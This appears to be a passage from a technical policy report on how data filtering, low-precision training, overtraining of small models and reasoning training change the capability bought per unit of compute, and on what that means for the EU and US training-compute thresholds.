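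The gains from data and design seem to overlap. Multiplied together they come to 44-fold, but the 2025 design and dataset combined improved on the 2019 pair by about 15-fold over six years, or a factor of 1.57 a year. The split between data and design is therefore less certain than it appears from the separate figures.

The experiment also provides little evidence about scale. Under the 20-token rule, a run of 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, has 9 billion. No model had to repeat much text, so a shortage of text could not affect the result. Patel and Han think the gains from data might matter less for larger models, which have more capacity to spare for lower-quality text.

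Part of the 12-fold gain could even grow with compute, because having more text helps more as runs get larger. OpenWebText is so small that a run of 10^25 operations would repeat it about 640 times, whereas the 2025 dataset draws on a far larger part of the web. The 2025 dataset is also better selected, but the advantage of stricter selection from the same pool shrinks in larger runs.

### Why losses on different datasets are hard to compare

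Patel and Han used benchmarks because a model's loss depends on how predictable the test text is as well as on what the model has learned. Gundlach and colleagues report that published estimates of the floor E range from 1.68 to 2.01 for two web datasets. A filter that keeps plain, repetitive pages would lower the loss on held-out text that passed the same filter, even if the model had learned less.

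Testing every model on the same text solves this problem but favours whichever training set resembles that text. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over three collections, including one of educational pages and one of synthetic text. That choice should have favoured filtered training data, which makes the better result for unfiltered text more convincing.

Benchmarks have a similar bias. The best classifier in DataComp-LM selects text that resembles questions and answers, which is the format of many benchmarks. Su and colleagues trained models on a strict and a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and both models averaged 53.2 over ten tasks. The model trained on the strict version scored 4.5 points higher on a test of common-sense questions and 4.7 points lower on a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. The strict version's efficiency gain over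 the looser one would therefore be above 1 on the first test and below 1 on the second.

Some filters are meant to remove a skill, and their effect can grow with compute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the largest models trained on filtered data needed over 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered model's loss on the removed subject.

### When the gain fades

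A filter's gain is transient if the pool of text is fixed and the developer keeps the same share of it as training runs grow. The gain should stay roughly level until the model has trained on the filtered text about four times. With DCLM-Baseline's 1 trillion distinct tokens, a compute-optimal run would reach that point at about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. With Nemotron-CC, it would do so at about 9 × 10^25 operations if only the original text counts, or 1.9 × 10^26 if rewritten text is as useful as new text. A developer who trains on ten times as many tokens per parameter would reach each of these points with a tenth of the compute.

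Developers can loosen the filter as their runs grow, so the gain shrinks gradually towards 1 instead of turning into a loss. They can also buy or generate more text, but frontier companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to tell how far this has moved the limit. With public web text alone, strict filtering helps a run of 10^23 operations more than one of 10^26.

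## Training in lower numerical precision

Lower numerical precision makes each operation cheaper, whereas mixture-of-experts designs and better data reduce the number of operations a developer needs for a given performance. At lower precision, that number stays about the same or rises slightly, because rounding errors make each operation a little less useful. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore gets more operations per dollar, and each one still counts in full towards a compute threshold.

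### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits widen the range of possible values, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between them.

| Common format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 8.4 million |
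| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
| 8-bit (FP8, E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The 4-bit format can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Rounding numbers to a format with fewer bits is called quantization.

Circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller than circuits that multiply long ones, so a chip can hold more of them. Short numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that, at peak speed, the company's GB200 chip multiplies matrices twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, and four times as fast in 4 bits. The newer GB300 is six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16. Real training runs gain less, because some of the work doesn't speed up.

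### How developers keep training stable

Most of the numbers in a model are far too small or too spread out for a 4-bit format to hold directly. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, deals with this by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, stored in 8 bits. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. The scale factor is then 0.002, which maps 0.012 to 6, the top of the 4-bit range. Another number in the block, 0.0051, becomes 2.55 and rounds to 3, so the chip treats it as 0.006. A third, 0.0003, becomes 0.15 and rounds to 0. (A second factor, shared by the whole matrix, keeps the block factors themselves within range.)

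If 0.15 were always rounded to 0, small adjustments in the same direction would be lost every time. This would be a problem for gradients, the numbers from which the training program calculates each adjustment to the parameters. NVIDIA therefore rounds gradients up or down at random. The probability of rounding up is proportional to the distance from the lower value, so 0.15 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.15. One unusually large number can also raise the scale factor so much that the other 15 numbers in its block round to zero. For some of the multiplications, NVIDIA first mixes the numbers in each block with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads a large value across its neighbours. The transform's effect cancels out in the final product.

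Even with all this, training failed when NVIDIA put all the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) into 4 bits. The company's recipe keeps about 15% of these layers in 16 bits, most of them at the end of the network. The attention calculation and the master copy of the parameters also stay in higher precision.

The exceptions limit the gain in speed. If 15% of the operations run at the 16-bit speed and the rest run four times as fast, training takes 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 36%, of the original time, which is a speed-up of at most 2.8 times.

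### Effective parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much performance the lost bits cost. They trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They found that training in low precision affects the loss in much the same way as making the model smaller. In DeepMind's loss formula, they replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number:

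N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

P is the number of bits, and γ is a fitted constant that describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because rounding affects the weights, the signals between layers and the stored values used in attention, and the three effects multiply. (The full fit has separate constants for each.)

Training compute is 6 × N × D, so losing a sixth of the effective parameters harms performance as much as losing a sixth of the compute, provided the developer rebalances model size and data. The effective share of parameters therefore equals the compute-equivalent gain f, measured in operations. It is below 1 and, in this formula, the same at every scale. The next table uses the paper's fitted constants and its assumption that the resources an operation uses are proportional to its bits.

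| Bits | Operations per dollar | Value of each operation (f) | Training value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.8 |

Training at 7 to 8 bits makes the most efficient use of compute, whatever the budget. But if the developer fixes the model's size in advance and spends extra compute only on more text, the best precision rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so heavily overtrained models may need more bits.

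The figure for 4 bits is the least reliable. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats, which lose more accuracy than floating-point formats of the same width, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. Their floating-point tests, on models of up to about 1.6 billion parameters, matched the predictions well until precision fell to 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula fits low-precision floating-point training poorly, and that training a low-precision model on more text eventually makes it worse. The best precision also depends on the training method, and was about 4 bits with the method in *QuEST* (2025), which is designed for very few bits. Researchers still use the idea of effective parameters, for example in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), but the value at each bit width depends on the training recipe.

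### Quantizing after training

Developers often train a model in 16 bits and then quantize it to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that quantization increases a model's loss more the longer the model has trained. In their fit, the increase grows with the amount of training text to the power 0.51 and shrinks with model size to the power 0.34. Doubling the text makes the increase about 42% larger, and each bit removed multiplies it by about 5. For their smallest models, extra training text eventually made the quantized version worse, even though the original kept improving.

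*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found nearly the same trend in a separate set of models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers took more than 1,500 versions of these models, saved at different points in training, and quantized them to 2, 3 or 4 bits. Doubling the training text increased the damage by 44%. The researchers suggest that a model can tolerate small changes from rounding early in training because its weights are still changing a lot, and that later, as the weights settle, it comes to depend on their finer digits.

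Their formula predicts that 4-bit quantization would cut the probability a model gives to the correct token by about 20% once a 7-billion-parameter model has trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion. These predictions extrapolate far beyond their data, which stopped at 206 billion tokens. The formula describes quantization after training, and Kumar and colleagues found that this does less damage to models trained in low precision.

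Two versions of a model with the same training compute can therefore differ in capability. A heavily overtrained model served in 4 bits may be weaker than a regulator would infer from its training compute. But the developer still has the original weights and could restore the lost performance at any time by serving those instead.

### Results at scale

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024 with 671 billion total parameters, mainly in 8 bits. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes it as the first success with this kind of 8-bit training at that size. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits saved about 16 gigabytes of memory per chip.

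In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit precision and compared it with an identical model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to just over 1.5% as the learning rate fell at the end. The two models scored almost equally on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU (62.58 for the 4-bit model and 62.62 for the 8-bit one). On coding tasks, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 and the 8-bit model 59.5, a difference that NVIDIA thinks may be noise.

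Closing a loss gap of 1.5% takes a lot of compute. In another of NVIDIA's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 finished with a loss 1.5% higher than its 16-bit equivalent, and one trained in an older 4-bit format finished 2.5% higher. The older format needed 36% more text to match NVFP4. If each 1% of loss takes 36% more text to remove, the remaining 1.5% would take nearly 60% more, which makes a 4-bit operation worth roughly 0.6 of a 16-bit one. That is three times the value in Kumar's formula. Combined with a 2.8-fold speed-up, it gives about 1.7 times as much training per dollar, which is no better than the estimate for 8 bits, though a GB300 would do somewhat better.

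*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit recipes on runs of up to a trillion tokens. The best, which rounds gradients more accurately, cut the gap to about 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and 0.8% for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. It still needed some layers in 16 bits. With every layer in 4 bits, the dense model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens, although a close variant of the recipe had worked on small models and short runs. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Small tests can make a 4-bit method look more durable than it is. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which also puts attention and the optimizer's stored values into 4 bits, reports a gap of 0.84%, but only for a 3-billion-parameter model and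 64 billion tokens.

NVIDIA has since used its 2025 recipe to train much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The table shows the loss gap for models trained with that recipe or a close version of it.

| Model | Training compute | Loss gap | Compared with |
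|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, 3 billion active | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.2% | Full 16-bit run |
| Dense, 8 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1.4% | Full 16-bit run |
| Dense, 12 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.5% | Full 8-bit run |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | Under 0.4% | Short 16-bit continuations |

The gap doesn't grow with compute here, but the last comparison is weaker than the others because NVIDIA didn't train a second Ultra in 16 bits. Instead, it switched the 4-bit model to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens at three points in training and compared the losses. Earlier work suggests that this switch recovers most of the lost performance, but any lasting damage from the first trillions of tokens would affect both versions. Because the loss curve flattens in larger runs, closing a 0.4% gap also takes more compute there than in a small run.

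Nemotron 3 Super also showed a side effect, in that the gradients for 7% of its parameters were exactly zero by the end of pre-training. In a smaller test, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as 16-bit training, and the excess disappeared when NVIDIA switched back to 16 bits.

In 2026, developers use all three widths. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* calls 16 bits standard practice and 8 bits essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projected that 8 bits could become the standard by about 2028. Epoch AI could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models, and the rest included many recent leading models. The released version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its experts' weights in 4 bits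 and most other weights in 8, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), but its developer could have trained it in a different format.

### The same budget in 16 and 8 bits

Suppose a developer can afford 8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit precision, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If training in 8 bits doubles the speed, the same money buys 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. If each 8-bit operation is 17% less effective than a 16-bit one, the result matches a 16-bit run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about 1.7 times as much training as the developer could otherwise afford.

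The table repeats the calculation for other budgets. The last column shows the operation count weighted by bit width, so an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. This weighting follows the compute formula that Kumar and colleagues use, C = (6/16) × N × D × P.

| Operations affordable in 16 bits | Operations in 8 bits | Equivalent 16-bit run | Count weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
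| 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Developers with enough computing time for between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations in 16 bits cross the EU threshold if they switch to lower precision. This is the right result for most of them, because their models are at least as good as a 16-bit model trained with 10^25 operations. Only those with enough time for between 5 and 6 × 10^24 16-bit operations cross it with a model slightly weaker than that. If overheads limited the speed-up to a factor of 1.6, developers would need enough time for at least 6.3 × 10^24 16-bit operations to cross. The same reasoning applies to the American threshold at ten times these amounts.

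Weighting operations by their number of bits would leave every developer's count unchanged by the switch to lower precision. In the third row, a model equivalent to a 16-bit run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations would count as 8 × 10^24 and would not trigger the extra duties. The weighted count is 40% too low for this model, while the plain count is 20% too high. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, also recommends counting all operations equally, on the grounds that their total number mainly drives capability.

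A threshold based on a weighted count would also be easier to avoid. A developer planning 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 16 bits could run the same number in 8 bits, halve the weighted count to 7.5 × 10^24, and lose only 17% of the training's value. Under the plain count, a developer just below the threshold instead has an incentive to stay with 16 bits, which gets about 20% more out of each operation but costs twice as much.

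Precision still matters for checking a plain count, because hardware-based estimates rely on a chip's peak speed, which depends on the numerical format. A cloud provider that knows only how many GB200 chips a customer used, and for how long, could misestimate the count by a factor of up to four. A weighted count would require a record of the format used in every layer. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 15% of operations in 16 bits and the rest in 4, the weighted count would be about 2.4 × 10^24, compared with a plain count of 6.6 × 10^24. If a 4-bit operation is worth 0.6 of a 16-bit one, the equivalent 16-bit run is about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly midway between the two counts on a logarithmic scale.

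## Training small models on more data than is compute-optimal

Developers use lower precision to make training cheaper, but when they overtrain a model, they spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less per use.

### Lifetime cost

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a model half the size costs half as much to run. The developer pays this cost with every request, whereas training is paid for once.

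DeepMind trained Chinchilla, its 2022 demonstration of the compute-optimal rule, on 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of open models up to July 2025, lists 286 for Meta's Llama 2-7B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The largest dense models, such as Llama 3.1-405B with 39, stayed closer to the rule.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. They fix the loss the model has to reach and look for the size N and training data D that minimise

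6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime of use. The first term is training compute and the second is running compute. With no use at all, the answer is the ordinary compute-optimal model. As use grows, the second term favours a smaller N, and the developer needs more data to make up for the lost parameters.

In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. With DeepMind's published constants, that model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations to train and 5.2 × 10^22 to run. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss with about 5.6 × 10^22 operations of training and 2.8 × 10^22 to run. Sardana and colleagues calculate that the smaller model uses 17% fewer operations in total, but it uses more in training,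 which is the only part a compute threshold measures.

The more a model will be used, the more it makes sense to overtrain it. A developer who wants to match a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens would use the least total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. This raises training compute by 29% but lowers the total for training and inference by 28%. The method assumes that developers can forecast demand before training, and that a smaller model of equal quality attracts no extra use.

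### How loss falls beyond the optimal ratio

Overtraining would be a gamble if nobody could predict its results. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

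L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The ratio M appears only in the bracket, so changing it moves the loss curve up or down without changing its slope. The measurements agreed with this, since the lines for different ratios were nearly parallel. Gadre and colleagues used only small runs, totaling 2.4 × 10^19 operations, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. They tuned their settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, so better settings might reduce the measured penalty for overtraining.

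The formula implies that if M is r times the optimal ratio, reaching the same loss takes ((r^η + r^(−η))/2)^(1/η) times as much training compute. The table uses η = 1/6, which corresponds to exponents of one third for both model size and data.

| Tokens per parameter | Training compute for the same loss | Running cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 640 | 2.6 | 28% |
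| 2,000 | 5.0 | 22% |
| 4,400 | 8.6 | 20% |

For a heavily used model, the first tenfold increase in tokens per parameter above the compute-optimal ratio saves more in running costs than it adds in training costs. Beyond about 2,000 tokens per parameter, training costs keep rising but running costs barely fall.

Sardana and colleagues tested higher ratios by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at up to 1,000 for some larger ones. They take this as evidence against a critical size below which a model can't match a compute-optimal one however long it trains. But loss can keep falling and still approach a limit, which the loss formula puts at E + A/N^α for a model with N parameters.

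They also found that constants fitted to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra data at extreme ratios. They first fitted the formula to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. When they added longer runs and refitted it, the predicted curves became flatter.

### The Qwen3-8B calculation

Qwen3-8B, a model described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), has 8.2 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,400 per parameter:

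C ≈ 6 × (8.2 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

To estimate how much of this compute the model's loss requires, the calculation needs constants for the loss formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Qwen3-8B, the size term is

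482 / (8.2 × 10^9)^0.3478 ≈ 0.172

and the data term is

2,085 / (3.6 × 10^13)^0.3658 ≈ 0.023

The size and data terms add up to 0.195 above the loss floor. A compute-optimal model with the same total must satisfy α × (size term) = β × (data term), so its size term is 0.100 and its data term is 0.095. Solving for N and D gives about 39 billion parameters and 0.74 trillion tokens.

| | Qwen3-8B | Compute-optimal model with the same loss |
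|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.2 billion | 39 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 0.74 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Operations per token in use | 1.6 × 10^10 | 7.8 × 10^10 |

Training therefore uses about ten times as much compute as is needed to reach the predicted loss. The smaller model uses less compute per token when it is run, and this saving offsets the extra training compute after about 26 trillion tokens.

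Almost all of Qwen3-8B's loss above the floor comes from its size, so training it on more text would help very little. By the formula, even unlimited text would only bring an 8.2-billion-parameter model level with a compute-optimal run of 3.5 × 10^23 operations. A developer could train a model of this size on 210 trillion tokens, passing the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and it would still fall short of that compute-optimal run.

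These figures extrapolate far beyond the data from DeepMind's runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens, a 72nd of Qwen3-8B's total, and seldom more than about 100 tokens per parameter. The constants also reflect the text and methods of 2022, so 2.01 is not an estimate of the real model's loss. The calculation compares two ways of using compute with the same training method.

The tenfold ratio depends on which fitted constants are used. DeepMind's original constants give a ratio of about 4, while those that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their runs, including the most overtrained, give about 17. Neither set is clearly better. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model the size of Chinchilla, which contradicts DeepMind's other results, and the Sardana constants imply only about 2 tokens per parameter for the compute-optimal model here. *Tokens-per-Parameter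 Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns that formulas fitted to too few tokens-per-parameter ratios extrapolate poorly. In one of the tests in *Skaling* (2026), a rival formula had less than half the error of DeepMind's when extrapolating in model size or in data.

### Neither durable nor transient

Overtraining makes less efficient use of training compute. Its compute-equivalent gain f is below 1, and is about 0.1 for Qwen3-8B. If the developer keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters as runs grow, the loss is durable, because the parallel curves found by Gadre and colleagues imply that f stays level. If the developer keeps the model the same size and only adds text, f falls as compute rises.

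Training smaller models on more data improves training efficiency only up to the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* notes that the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to DeepMind's produced smaller models trained on more data. That switch was a durable gain in training efficiency because it moved developers towards the compute-optimal ratio. Overtraining shifts the ratio further in the same direction, past the optimum.

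Overtraining counts as a gain if efficiency is defined by lifetime compute instead, but whether the gain lasts then depends on demand as well as on the method. For a compute-optimal run of 10^25 operations, serving 2 trillion tokens would add only about 12% to the total, and choosing a smaller model would save around 1%. The 17% saving in the 13-billion-parameter example therefore shrinks with scale if use doesn't grow. If use grows in proportion to training data, the saving stays roughly level.

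### When longer training harms the finished model

The loss formula covers only pre-training, and a model with a lower pre-training loss can be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They used the best learning rate for each version and averaged three runs.

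Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always improved the 1-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

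All the OLMo-1B versions came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so later versions differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training data. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained new models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics and code. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Beyond some point, this sensitivity outweighed the improvement from extra text. Smaller learning rates in fine-tuning delayed that point, but sometimes left the model worse at the fine-tuning task.

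*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the harm depends heavily on how the developer ends pre-training. The paper links the harm to sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights move slightly. In SmolLM3-3B, an open model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training, sharpness was flat at first and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. Forgetting during fine-tuning increased at the same point. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, and most of its experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

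Developers may be able to avoid some of the damage by keeping the learning rate constant. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens this way. Its pre-training loss was 0.048 higher than with the best falling schedule, but its average score after fine-tuning was 0.7 points higher. In shorter runs with 8-billion-parameter models, the advantage after fine-tuning was 1.1 points. They compared schedules at a fixed amount of text, so their results don't show that a constant rate makes unlimited training safe.

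Another remedy is to train with an optimizer that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the original finding, tested this method. A 60-million-parameter model trained this way on 192 billion tokens forgot 80% less when fine-tuned on code. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so for a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the researchers used it only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. This reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%, and reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization, which also grows with overtraining, by 40%. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay in pre-training also improved results after fine-tuning.

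Overtraining does not become harmful at a fixed number of tokens. Qwen3-8B's ratio of training tokens to parameters is above the one at which OLMo-1B declined, but a different learning-rate schedule or model size could move that point. Where overtraining does cause harm, a compute count can rank the worse of two versions of the same model higher. The OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens used about 30% more operations than the earlier version, which performed better.

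### Overtraining for repeated attempts

Developers increasingly have models attempt a problem many times. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, which strengthens the case for overtraining. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) optimized the number of attempts, k, together with model size, N, and the amount of training data, D. They set one limit on training compute, 6 × N × D, and another on running compute, 2 × N × k.

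If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds about 75% of the time in 27 attempts. A larger model that has enough compute for only one attempt would need a 75% chance of success on that attempt to match that.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They then compared overtrained and compute-optimal models, giving each 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and the same running budget. On LAMBADA, where models predict a passage's last word, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. It succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters. The overtrained models did better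 on all eight tasks, though on some of them every model scored close to zero.

Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. On a set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best compute-optimal one. The ideal amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, which fits the finding that overtrained models are harder to adapt.

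These results support heavy overtraining when a program can check the answers, as with code that must pass tests. The score counts a success if any attempt is right, but a user who can't recognise the right answer gets less from repeated attempts. The forecasts for runs of up to 10^25 operations are also extrapolations from models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### A high count and a wide spread

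Overtraining can push a modest model over a legal compute threshold. In the Commission's example, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models. Based on the scaling-law constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/80 of the compute.

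The same could happen at 10^25 FLOP, but the limited supply of text makes it harder. At Qwen3-8B's ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of that size would produce a model of about 19 billion parameters, whose predicted loss would match that of a compute-optimal run of roughly 10^24 FLOP. The run would need 86 trillion tokens, so the developer would probably have to repeat text or generate more.

A small model can also pose more risk than a larger one with the same loss, because more people can run it. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3-8B takes about 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss takes 78 gigabytes and would normally need data-centre hardware. The smaller model can also process nearly five times as many tokens with the same computing power, which matters for misuse that depends on volume, such as fraud or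 automated hacking. A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Overtraining is one cause, but better methods and distillation also make small models stronger. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, although many leading open models are too large for a home computer.

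A training compute count that overstates a model's capability may therefore reflect its total risk more accurately, but only by coincidence. In the earlier table, going from 2,000 to 4,400 tokens per parameter at the same loss raises training compute by about 70% but reduces the compute needed to run the model by only about 12%.

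## Gains from reasoning training, distillation and computing at the time of use

The scaling laws in earlier sections predict a model's loss at the end of pre-training. Current models owe much of their ability to later reasoning training and to the computing they do while answering. Small models also gain a lot by learning from the outputs of stronger ones.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

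Developers train models to reason by applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out the intermediate steps, and over many rounds learns to make good use of much longer reasoning.

Generating the attempts can take as much computing as learning from them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 42 billion active parameters. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of its reinforcement learning, updating the parameters for 43.5%, and grading the attempts for 12.7%. The European and American laws all count reinforcement learning, though it is less clear whether the EU's total includes running a grader.

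Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this reinforcement learning stage, and the model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3 and that reinforcement learning reaches only 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training, because generating text uses chips less fully. On those assumptions, and with chips that peak at 10^15 operations per second, Xiaomi's budget would buy very roughly 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24, so reinforcement learning added perhaps 2 to 16%.

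Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, meaning the factor by which pre-training compute would have to increase to raise scores by the same amount. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

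The tenfold figure includes the effect of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and Ho and Berg used the difference to attribute roughly a factor of 3 to training and another factor of 3 to longer thinking. Even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training comes from longer answers.

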